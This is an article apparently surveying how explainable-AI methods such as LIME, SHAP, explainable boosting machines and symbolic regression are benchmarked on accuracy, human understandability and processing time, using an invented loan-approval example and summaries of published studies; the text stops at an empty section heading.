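# Benchmarking explainable AI methods on performance, understandability and processing time

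## Explainable AI methods and the three criteria

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases to turn a set of inputs, called features, into a prediction. For example, a model might use an applicant's income and debts to predict the chance that a loan goes unpaid. Some models are short enough to write out on half a page. Others, such as deep neural networks and ensembles (which combine the outputs of many small models), have so many parts that nobody can follow how they produce a prediction. Researchers call these models black boxes.

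There are now many XAI methods, and anyone choosing one needs a way to compare them. A benchmark compares methods on the same tasks with the same measurements. For XAI, it can measure how well the model predicts, how well people understand the model from the explanation, and how much computation the whole process takes.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explainers

An interpretable model's own structure serves as its explanation. A post-hoc explainer is a separate procedure that explains a model after it has been trained. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model is too hard to read, so people need a simpler model that approximates it. As Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, an interpretable model lets people read the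 actual computation, while a post-hoc explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.

The most familiar interpretable model is the decision tree, a series of branching yes-or-no questions about the features, with a prediction at the end of each branch. Ordinary tree-building programs choose one question at a time without revising earlier choices. Newer ones search for a tree that is both small and accurate. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements, and the first statement that fits the case gives the prediction.

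A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so the risk of default might climb steeply as debts go from 30% to 50% of income and then level off. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns its curves by boosting, which means fitting many small corrections in turn, each to the errors that remain. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in *InterpretML* and reported that it can be as accurate as many black-box models. An EBM's prediction is a sum, so each feature's contribution to it is exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes. Symbolic regression searches through mathematical expressions for a short formula that fits the data, and uses that formula as the model.

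*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of two post-hoc explainers that appear in almost every comparison. To explain one prediction, LIME generates altered copies of the input, for example a text with some words removed, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The user sees a short list of features with their weights. These weights describe the explained model only near that input, so a feature that matters a great deal there may matter little elsewhere.

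SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction, called the base value, among the features. The base value and the features' contributions therefore add up to the prediction. Each contribution is an average over all the orders in which the features could enter the calculation, which makes the exact values slow to compute.

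Some explainers return counterfactual explanations instead of weights. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the features that would have produced a different and usually more favourable prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

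Example-based explanations present other cases that the model treats as similar. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. Examples can also come from an interpretable model such as k-nearest neighbours, which predicts directly from the most similar stored cases, so the examples shown are the ones used to make the prediction.

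### One refused loan in four explanation styles

*Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023) sorts explainers by style, the form an explanation takes. It illustrates rules, prototypes (typical cases) and counterfactuals with predictions about people's incomes.

In an invented example, a loan applicant earns 32,000 euros a year, has debts equal to 45% of that income, missed two payments in the past two years and has been in the same job for one year. The bank has two models, a small decision tree and an ensemble of several hundred trees, and would refuse the loan using either one. The ensemble estimates the risk of default at 62%, above the bank's limit of 50%.

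| Explanation style | Where it comes from | What the loan officer sees (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | The decision tree itself | Debts above 40% of income? Yes. Any missed payment in two years? Yes. Refuse. |
| Feature scores | SHAP, applied to the ensemble | Average risk 20%. Debts +22 points, missed payments +15, time in job +8, income −3. Risk for this applicant 62%. |
| Counterfactual | A counterfactual search on the ensemble | With debts at 33% of income and everything else unchanged, the loan would have gone through. |
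| Examples | The ensemble's most similar past cases | Three earlier applicants with debts of 43%, 46% and 48% of income and two missed payments each. Two defaulted, one repaid. |

These outputs have little in common beyond the refusal. The feature scores rank the reasons but don't show how much debt would have been acceptable. The counterfactual gives that amount but omits the missed payments, which raised the risk by 15 points. With the examples, the officer has to guess which similarity mattered. The tree's 40% and the counterfactual's 33% do not conflict, since they come from different models. The counterfactual is by far the most useful output if the officer is asked what would have reversed the decision, while the feature scores are the most useful if the question is which factor weighed most. Any test of understanding therefore risks favouring one style of explanation through its choice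 of questions.

### The three criteria

Predictive performance is how well the model's outputs match the true answers on data it was not trained on.

Understandability is how far an explanation enables its readers to predict, describe and check the model's behaviour, for instance to work out its output for a new applicant. A reader may like an explanation without being able to do any of this. Understandability also depends on who is reading. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine-learning practitioners may cope with a small network of probabilities, where lay readers would be more comfortable with a few weighted features. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use the terms interpretability, comprehensibility, understandability, transparency and explainability inconsistently.

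Processing time is the one-time computation a method needs to train the model and prepare the explainer, plus the computation it needs for each further explanation.

Most authors use "performance" to mean accuracy, but Lundberg and Lee use "computational performance" to mean speed. Accuracy is a property of the model, and a post-hoc explainer doesn't change the model. Lipton counts this as an advantage because people can interpret an opaque model without giving up any of its predictive power. But it also means that a benchmark can't use accuracy to compare post-hoc explainers of the same model. Suppose the invented bank's ensemble classifies 85 of every 100 new applications correctly. That figure stays at 85 whether the bank uses LIME or SHAP to explain the results. It changes only if the bank switches to a different model, such as the small tree, which classifies 82 correctly.

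Explainers of the same model vary in faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects what the model does, and which is also called fidelity or correctness. If income hardly affects the ensemble's output but an explainer ranks low income first, the explanation is unfaithful, however accurate the ensemble is. If the explainer builds a simpler model to approximate the original, a common check is to count how often the two give the same output.

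Faithfulness also differs from understandability. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an explanation must usually be faithful to be useful, but that a faithful one can still be too coarse to give any insight. For the refusal above, "the applicant's finances" would be a correct but nearly useless explanation. An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Lipton describes systems in which one model acts and another, trained on human explanations, writes a plausible justification that can have little to do with the decision. Readers have difficulty detecting this. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that a person who sees a strange explanation cannot confidently tell whether the explainer has failed or the model itself is flawed.

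### Three levels of evaluation

A computer can measure accuracy and processing time unaided, but understanding happens in people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), the standard account of how to evaluate understanding, distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, has real users do their real task. For the loan model, loan officers work through applications with the explanations in front of them while the researcher counts how many of the model's errors they catch. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might see an explanation and an applicant's details and try to predict the model's output. This costs less and allows larger groups, but the results may not hold for loan officers doing their real work. Functionally-grounded evaluation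 involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for understanding that is easier to measure, such as the number of questions in a decision tree.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being studied. They also point out that computation alone can't settle how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few example cases, because the two are measured in different units. Billa and colleagues faced this problem with their sixteen interpretable methods and chose not to rank interpretability across kinds of model. They only counted non-zero weights within the linear family and nodes within trees.

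Most size proxies are based on an idea that Lipton calls simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation by hand in reasonable time. No type of model has this property automatically. A linear model with thousands of weights lacks it, as does a very long rule list or a deep tree, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than any of them. A tree can also be large even when each decision follows a short path through it. Billa and colleagues limited their ordinary trees to six levels of questions. A full tree of that depth has 63 questions and 64 end points, but a single applicant passes through only six questions. Whether such a tree counts as simple depends on whether the reader wants to check one decision or understand the whole policy.

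### Why one criterion is not enough

Choosing a model by predictive performance alone can go wrong even when the accuracy figure is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. They then used LIME to explain its predictions and found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test posts had the same pattern, so the classifier scored well on them, but it would have been of little use on text from other sources.

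Selecting on understandability alone would lead to a worse choice. In the invented bank, one applicant in five defaults. A model that approves everybody can be explained in one sentence, and every reader could predict its output perfectly. It would be right 80% of the time but would catch no defaulters.

Naive Bayes is an old, simple method that treats features as independent of one another within each class. It was among the fastest classifiers to train in the comparison by Billa and colleagues, but it predicted poorly on most of their 79 classification datasets.

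A benchmark must measure processing time as well as performance and understandability. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiologists reading scans of stroke patients, where every minute counts and a full explanation may arrive too late to help. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) found that LIME, running on a laptop, took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a 1,000-tree ensemble but about ten minutes to explain one from an image-recognition network. Hardware has improved since, but the gap between the two models is more informative than the times themselves. Making a model simpler can also take more computation. The optimal sparse trees that Billa and colleagues tested had far fewer nodes than ordinary decision trees and predicted almost as well, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train.

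### How often researchers test explanations on people

Understandability has the least evidence of the three criteria. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. The team read those and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed papers that described their human studies in other words. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

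Moshkovitz and colleagues used a different method and got a slightly higher figure. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 11% of the papers included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample of answers. The count also leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. For machine-learning research, about one paper in ten seems a fairer estimate of how many include a user study than one in 140.

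Existing studies vary in quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

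## Existing benchmarks that combine the criteria

Several research teams have built benchmarks that cover two or three of the criteria. They measure accuracy and computing time in similar ways but differ in what they measure in place of understandability. Some score explainers on automatic tests, some count the parts of a model, and one team asked people for ratings. This choice strongly influences which methods rank highest.

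### Automatic tests of explainers

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) ran more than 16 post-hoc explainers through more than 22 functional tests. Each test consists of a dataset, a model trained on it and a requirement for a correct explanation. In one test, the model predicts 80 for a patient with both a cough and a fever, and 0 for everyone else. The two symptoms affect the prediction equally, so an explainer should give them equal importance. It scores 1 if it does and 0 if the two values differ by more than one unit. In a variant, a cough adds 10 by itself, and the explainer passes only if it ranks the cough above the fever.

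The tests check for patterns such as "equal" or "larger than" rather than exact numbers, so the same test can apply to explainers that work in different ways. The team drew every test from earlier papers. It dropped tests that detect the same fault as another test, and tests where researchers could defend opposite answers. The team ran each explainer once with its default settings to reproduce what an inexperienced data scientist would do.

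Every test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the tests fall into five categories:

- Fidelity: does the explanation reflect the model?
- Fragility: can someone manipulate the explanation?
- Stability: does the explanation change too much when the data or the model change slightly?
- Simplicity: can users easily reason about the model from the explanation?
- Stress: does the explainer cope with large inputs?

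An explainer receives a score in each of the five categories, and the average is its "comprehensibility" score. The benchmark's website plots this score against average execution time and marks the Pareto front. An explainer is on the front if no other explainer is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

Averaging can hide large differences. Suppose the invented bank is choosing between two explainers for its ensemble. Explainer A scores 1.0 for fidelity, 0.1 for fragility and 0.9 in each of the other categories. Explainer B scores 0.8 for fidelity, fragility and stability, and 0.7 for simplicity and stress. Both average 0.76, but A's explanations are much easier to manipulate than B's. In the real results, an explainer's best and worst categories were on average 72 percentage points apart. The categories also count equally, however many tests they contain. The sample tests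 that Belaid and colleagues list include six for fidelity and only one for fragility, so the fragility test can move the final score as much as all six fidelity tests together.

Half of the explainers had a comprehensibility score between 0.70 and 0.85, and none scored perfectly. Belaid and colleagues attribute this clustering to the explainers' common design, since most of them permute feature values. Small differences within this range probably mean little, because the explainers were not all run on the same tests. Many explainers work only with certain kinds of model, and the average explainer could be run on about 12 tests. Execution times are also hard to compare because they depend mainly on the stress tests, so an explainer that cannot be run on those tests may look faster than it is.

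The more serious concern is that the score may not measure comprehensibility, since the benchmark involves no human participants. Belaid and colleagues start from a definition of comprehensibility as the effort a person needs to interpret a model correctly. They equate this effort with the number of operations a user must perform to obtain a correct explanation, such as running the explainer several times or checking for manipulation, and they treat each failed test as requiring additional operations.

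The assumption is partly reasonable, because an unstable explainer does make extra work for its users. But it covers only the work of obtaining a correct explanation, not the work of reading it. An explainer that returned correct scores for 200 features could pass every test and still overwhelm a loan officer. Even the simplicity category doesn't involve reading. Its sample tests check mathematical properties, such as whether an explainer detects that the model ignores a feature. The comprehensibility score is therefore better interpreted as a measure of faithfulness and robustness.

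Bodria and colleagues kept their measurements separate. Besides running time and fidelity, they measured three properties of explainers:

- Stability compares the explanation of an input with the explanations of similar inputs. For each similar input, the change in the explanation is divided by the change in the input, and the largest ratio is the result. If two applicants differ by 100 euros of income and get completely different explanations, the ratio is high and the explainer is unstable.
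- Faithfulness removes features from the input, starting with those the explainer ranks highest, and records how the model's performance falls. A sharp early drop suggests that the explainer found the features that matter.
- Monotonicity adds features one at a time, from the least to the most important, and checks whether performance keeps rising.

For tabular data, they applied these measures to explainers of a logistic regression and two boosted ensembles, using one dataset on incomes and one on German credit applicants. They state that they did not evaluate the explanations with people, and they print examples so that readers can judge them. They also remark that non-experts usually find feature scores hard to understand, because there are many variables and the plots aren't self-explanatory. None of their measurements would detect this problem.

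Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) include a stand-in for readability in *BEExAI*. Their library computes nine metrics for explainers that produce feature scores, and they report results from about 50 tabular datasets. Six metrics concern faithfulness and one concerns robustness. The other two measure what they call complexity, which is meant to capture how clear an explanation is to a human. An explanation does well on these two if a few features have most of the importance.

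LIME came first on both complexity metrics for every dataset when the explained model was XGBoost, a boosted ensemble. Sithakoul and colleagues had expected it to do well because its linear models give most features no weight. LIME's lead thus follows from its design and is not evidence that people understand it better. A sampling version of SHAP usually won on most of the faithfulness metrics. For a neural network that predicts diamond prices, LIME scored 0.79 for sparseness and SHAP 0.48, but on one faithfulness metric LIME scored 0.73 and SHAP 0.88. Determining whether LIME's shorter explanation is worth the loss of faithfulness would require human assessment, which the team leaves to future work.

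The team also reports how well each model predicts, although this can't be used to compare explainers of the same model. On the diamond data, the neural network had an R² of 0.979 and XGBoost had 0.993. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a model accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

### Model size

Benchmarks of interpretable models can rank methods by accuracy, but for understandability they usually rely on the size of the model.

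The most developed example is Cava Lab's *SRBench*, a benchmark for symbolic regression with editions in 2018, 2021 and 2025. For the 2021 edition, *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 symbolic regression methods with 7 other machine-learning methods on 252 regression problems, in which the model predicts a number. Of these problems, 122 have no target formula, and the other machine-learning methods ran only on those. The rest have known equations, many from physics, so the benchmark can also record how often a method finds the right equation. Cava Lab's results page reports each method's R² on test data, model size and training time, and plots the trade-offs among them. These cover all three criteria, with model size used as a substitute for understandability.

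*Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which covers 25 symbolic regression methods. The benchmark measures a formula's size by counting every operator, constant and variable, so 0.090 + D has size 3. It uses this count for every method because the programs' own measures of complexity are often incompatible. It counts each formula almost exactly as the program returns it, since automatic simplification is unreliable and sometimes makes a formula longer.

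The new edition uses only 24 datasets, but runs each method 30 times per dataset instead of 10. Imai Aldeia and colleagues criticized the earlier edition because overall averages hid which methods suited which problems, and because half of the problems without a target formula were variations on one family of artificial datasets. They also gave every method the same limits, with up to six hours for tuning its settings and one hour for the final training run on a single processor core. They reported training time and estimated the energy each method used.

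No method did best on every dataset. On one, FFX had the best accuracy, while Rils-Rols was slightly less accurate but produced a smaller formula. These results alone don't determine which method is preferable, because that depends on how much a reader gains from the smaller formula.

Half of the datasets in the 2025 edition come from scientific relationships such as Kepler's and Hubble's laws. The results on these datasets show a limit of judging formulas by accuracy and size. Only one method recovered one of the known laws, Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the period of their pulsation. The other methods generally returned a longer formula that fitted the data better or a shorter one that fitted worse. With noisy data, the longer formula often fitted better because it also fitted the noise. A small size also doesn't guarantee that a reader can use the formula.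 One result, 0.24 + 1.76 tanh *x*, has a size of only 6 but means little to a reader who doesn't know the hyperbolic tangent.

Billa and colleagues compared a wider range of interpretable models. Nine of their sixteen entries were for regression and seven for classification, and four methods appeared in both groups. They tested the models on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets, using one processor core per run.

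In regression, EBMs ranked first. The next group was symbolic regression, an additive model called IGANN that learns its curves with neural networks, and a linear model extended with powers and products of the features. Decision trees, k-nearest neighbours and the plain linear models came last. EBMs had a small lead over symbolic regression in average rank, but the difference in R² was not statistically significant, so a compact formula can come close to the most accurate interpretable models.

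Symbolic regression was less competitive on datasets with many cases, and longer training did not help. The formulas stayed very short even with plenty of data, so Billa and colleagues suspected that the program's strong bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. If they are right, a benchmark that gives extra credit for small size would reward the same bias that lowered the accuracy.

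The methods had no comparable ranking in classification. EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes was behind, but the results of the other five methods overlapped heavily. The team also tried to use characteristics of the dataset, such as its size and how much the classes overlap, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked fairly well for regression but hardly at all for classification. The invented bank has a classification problem, since it wants to separate applicants who will default from those who won't. A published ranking would therefore be of little use, and the bank would have to try several methods on its own data.

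In classification, IGANN took even longer to train than the optimal sparse trees, which took about a hundred times as long as ordinary trees. There is no comparable time for symbolic regression because the program was set to keep searching until it reached the limit, so its training time would have reflected this setting rather than the speed of the method.

Billa and colleagues refused to rank interpretability across kinds of model because they know of no objective common measure. As a warning, they cite an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues, whose criteria ranked decision trees low for interpretability. The refusal seems justified, but it means that a bank choosing between a sparse tree and an EBM, for example, gets figures on accuracy and training time but no information on which model its loan officers would understand better.

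### Ratings from people

In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) used ratings from people to compare very different kinds of model and test the common assumption that explainability falls steadily as performance rises. In the usual diagram of this assumption, linear regression is the easiest to explain and the least accurate. Decision trees come next, followed by support vector machines (which separate classes with the widest possible margin), ensembles and finally deep neural networks.

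The first experiment recruited two groups of medical students online. After careless responses were removed, 100 students had judged predictions of heart disease and 101 had judged predictions of brain tumours. The heart data covered 303 patients with 13 features each, and the tumour data contained 3,762 brain scans. Participants saw a prediction from each algorithm with whatever explanation the algorithm naturally provides, and rated how good the explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not know how accurate the models were.

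| Algorithm | Heart disease: accuracy | Heart disease: median rating | Brain tumour: accuracy | Brain tumour: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest (an ensemble of trees) | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

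Accuracy roughly followed the expected order, but the ratings did not. They formed three groups, with the two tree-based methods at the top, linear regression and the support vector machine in the middle, and the neural network at the bottom. The random forest was both more accurate and better rated than linear regression on each dataset, so choosing between those two involves no trade-off. The assumed trade-off did hold for the neural network, which had the best accuracy and the worst rating on both datasets. However, its accuracy was only about 2 points ahead of the next-best method on the heart data, compared with 23 points on the scans.

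Two of these results are weaker than they look. The random forest contained 100 trees, but participants did not see all of them, so they rated a display that was far simpler than the model. Linear regression was also a poor representative of simple models on the scans, because its 44.5% accuracy was lower than the 55% that always answering "no tumour" would have achieved.

In the second experiment, 98 people rated explanations of the neural network for brain scans. Only the explanation varied, while the model and its accuracy of 89.5% stayed the same. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 3 for a picture of the areas that the network generally relies on, 4 for a hypothetical change to the scan that would alter the prediction, and 5 for a picture of the areas that did not matter. Two explanations reached 6: a picture of the areas that mattered for this scan, and a set of similar scans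 with their predictions. These two explanations therefore raised the median rating by four points without any loss of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each algorithm has a fixed place on a trade-off curve.

These experiments measured what people thought of the explanations, not what they learned from them, since nobody had to predict the model's output or find one of its errors. Herm and colleagues assume that ratings, understanding and task performance go together, but they did not measure this. They also compared the explanation types without considering how correctly each one explains the model. Participants may have liked the highlighted areas because these marked the tumour, and such a picture would be just as appealing if the network had relied on something else. The results are good evidence against ranking algorithms by assumed explainability, but much weaker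 evidence that people understand trees better than linear models.

### Which criteria each benchmark covers

| Benchmark | What it compares | Predictive performance | In place of understandability | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belaid and colleagues | Post-hoc explainers | Not compared | Average score on functional tests | Average execution time |
| Bodria and colleagues | Mostly post-hoc explainers | Not among the measures of explainers | No human measure; printed examples for readers to judge | Running time |
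| Sithakoul and colleagues | Post-hoc explainers that give feature scores | Accuracy, F1 or R² of the explained model | Concentration of importance in a few features | Not among the nine metrics |
| La Cava and colleagues | Symbolic regression and other methods | R² | Model size | Training time |
| Imai Aldeia and colleagues | Symbolic regression | R² | Formula size | Training time and energy |
| Billa and colleagues | Interpretable models | R² or F1 | Number of weights or nodes, within one family only | Training time |
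| Herm and colleagues | Five algorithms, then five explanation types | Accuracy | Ratings from 100, 101 and 98 people | Not measured |

F1 is a score for classification that takes both missed cases and false alarms into account.

None of the benchmarks in the table measures all three criteria with human participants. The two editions of SRBench report a figure for each criterion but had no participants. Herm and colleagues did use participants but did not record computing time. Belaid and colleagues mention another benchmark that relies on human evaluation alone.

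SRBench++, a 2024 offshoot of SRBench, seems to come closest to combining the three criteria. According to Imai Aldeia and colleagues, it tested a smaller set of symbolic regression methods on artificial data for accuracy, resistance to noise, choice of relevant features, extrapolation and interpretability. Its full title includes "domain-expert interpretation", which suggests that specialists judged the formulas. It also limited running time, which keeps slow methods from gaining an unfair advantage but doesn't show how much faster one method is than another. SRBench++ covers only formulas, so it avoids having to compare a formula with a tree or a list of feature scores.

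Computing time would be the easiest missing measurement to add. Herm and colleagues trained each model 15 times to estimate its accuracy, and could have recorded the training times without recruiting more participants. Replacing the ratings with a test of understanding would have taken much more work, because they would have needed questions that people could answer from a tree, a set of weights or a highlighted scan.

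## Choosing what to compare and what to hold constant

A benchmark can easily end up comparing things of different kinds. A common example is comparing SHAP with a decision tree. The tree is a model, while SHAP needs a model to explain and produces numbers that somebody still has to turn into a chart.

Suppose loan officers understand a small tree better than an ensemble explained by SHAP. The tree may be easier to predict because it is simpler, SHAP may have described the ensemble poorly, or the officers may have misread the SHAP chart. The result alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

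### The pipeline as the unit of comparison

The comparison makes sense if each entry is a pipeline made up of a model, any explainer, and the display shown to the reader. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue for treating these parts as separate, because a test of the whole system may not show which part succeeded or failed. The same explainer can be used with different displays, and vice versa. Sokol and Vogt recommend testing the parts as software engineers do, first alone, then in combination, and then as part of the finished product.

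The model affects how useful an explainer is. In an experiment in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), people using post-hoc explanations to complete a task needed an average of 8.00 steps with a model trained to be easier to explain, and 11.45 with a normally trained model.

How an explanation is displayed also matters. Some participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data protection law, found the design of a SHAP plot confusing, and one said that written text was usually easier to understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered more accurately and quickly with decision tables than with trees or rules. Because a tree can be rewritten as a table, the label "decision tree" does not fully specify what readers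 will see.

The rest of the invented bank's benchmark uses five pipelines. Its loan data have 20 features, and it has 10,000 cases to explain.

| Pipeline (invented) | Model | Explainer | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shallow decision tree | None needed | The tree |
| B | EBM | None needed | A curve for each feature |
| C | Boosted trees | SHAP | Bar chart of feature scores |
| D | The same boosted trees | Counterfactual search | Changes that would reverse the decision |
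| E | The same boosted trees | None | The prediction alone |

### One model with several explainers

C, D and E use the same model, so they make the same predictions. If readers understand one of them better, the explanation must be the cause. This design suits a bank that has already chosen its model and wants to know which explanation to add, if any. It doesn't separate the effect of the explainer from that of the display, because C and D differ in both. To test the explainer alone, the bank could show LIME's scores in the same kind of bar chart as SHAP's.

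*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used this design with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed online purchases, most of which a random forest had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. LIME and two explainers for tree models, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, each supplied the six features with the largest scores, shown in the same red and green format. In other conditions the analysts saw only the transaction data, or the data and the model's risk score. Two more conditions added fake explanations, one made of random features and the other of irrelevant features such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. Each condition had 500 transactions.

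The analysts took 79 seconds per decision with the data alone, 51 seconds with the score added, and between 58 and 67 seconds with a real explanation as well. Without the score-only condition, the explanations would have appeared to speed up the work, when overall they slowed it down. They also didn't significantly improve the decisions, measured by the revenue lost through errors, and the fake explanations gave similar results. One weakness is that the analysts worked through the explanation conditions in sequence, with TreeSHAP first and the fake explanations last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the end.

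Using a separate group for each kind of explanation prevents participants from carrying over what they learned from one kind to another. The experiment in *CoAX* (2026) did this by assigning each of its 335 participants to one of two kinds of feature score or to no explanation.

The design also works for explanations in different styles. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained a neural network on each of two datasets and explained it to 340 people with a small decision tree, a set of weights or a mixture of both. They chose test cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so neither style could do better by being more faithful.

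The better style depended on the data, so a result from a single dataset is weak evidence about a style in general. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree and 65.6% with the weights. For wine, people who had to work from memory did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree may have done well with mushrooms because the relationships in those data were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller.

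A study can also change the model without making this obvious. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five explanation methods. LIME and two others could explain any black box, but the Prototype method was itself a neural network that produced its own explanations. Prototype raised people's accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 percentage points, the largest gain of the five. The study measured gains against people's accuracy before they saw explanations, which partly corrects for a model whose predictions are easy to guess, but some of Prototype's gain may still come from the different model and not from the use of examples.

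### Several models, each with its own display

A and B differ in both model and display. Comparing them shows which complete pipeline people understand better, but not why. If people understand the tree better, the EBM itself may be harder to understand, or 20 curves may be too many for one screen. A bank choosing between the two may not need to know the reason, but a researcher who wants to improve EBMs does.

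The comparison between A and C is of the same kind, but adds an explainer as a further difference. A may not win, even though its model is interpretable. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Bell and colleagues that tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its key features, and found that interpretable models had no inherent advantage over black boxes.

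*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared three interpretable image models with a post-hoc explainer that highlights parts of a picture. The task was the same for all four methods. Participants saw four predictions for a photo, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The interface differed by method, and the researchers tried to make each one as favourable to its method as possible.

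One of the models, ProtoTree, had 511 decision points. Following it meant answering up to ten questions about each photo, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. The main study therefore used a much shorter display, in which participants made only the last two decisions themselves. This made the test feasible, but the result applies to the shortened display and may not hold for someone who has to follow the whole tree.

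### Every model with every explainer

A crossed design varies two or more parts independently and tests every combination. It can show how much each part contributes and whether the effect of one depends on another.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people estimated flat prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Another group had no model. Predictions for the test flats were the same in all four model conditions, so any difference between those groups must have come from the presentation.

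People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. A study that tested only one model size would have reached a misleading conclusion about whether showing the weights helps.

The number of combinations to compare grows quickly. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,560 combinations of explainers, models, datasets and metrics, which was possible because the benchmark had no human participants. Some combinations were still missing because three of the 17 explainers work only with one family of neural networks.

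For the invented bank, a full crossing would pair each of the three models with SHAP, counterfactuals and no explanation, which makes nine groups. The tree and the curves, each displaying only its own model, would add two more. With 50 people in each of the 11 groups, the bank would need 550 participants instead of the 250 needed for the original five pipelines.

A less demanding option is to add one group that sees the shallow tree's predictions explained by a SHAP bar chart. *Improving Explanations* (2026) applied SHAP to every model, including a decision tree, to make the models comparable, but noted that there are more faithful ways to tell which features matter in a tree. The extra group would split the comparison between A and C into two steps.

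| Comparison (invented) | What differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| C or D with E | Presence of an explanation | Does the explanation help people understand the boosted trees? |
| C with D | Explainer and display | Which explanation suits the boosted trees better? |
| A with B | Model and display | Which interpretable model, shown in its own way, do people understand better? |
| A with C | Model, explainer and display | Which complete pipeline do people understand better? |
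| A with the tree explained by SHAP | Explainer and display | Is the tree easier to understand from its own structure than from a bar chart? |
| The tree explained by SHAP with C | Model | Is the same kind of chart more useful for a simpler model? |

E is a baseline only for C and D. People may be able to guess much of what a shallow tree will do without any explanation, so subtracting E's score from A's would count the effect of the model's simplicity as an effect of the display. A and B need their own baselines. The bank could recruit more groups or, like Hase and Bansal, test the same people before and after they see the explanation.

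### Readers, tasks and subject matter

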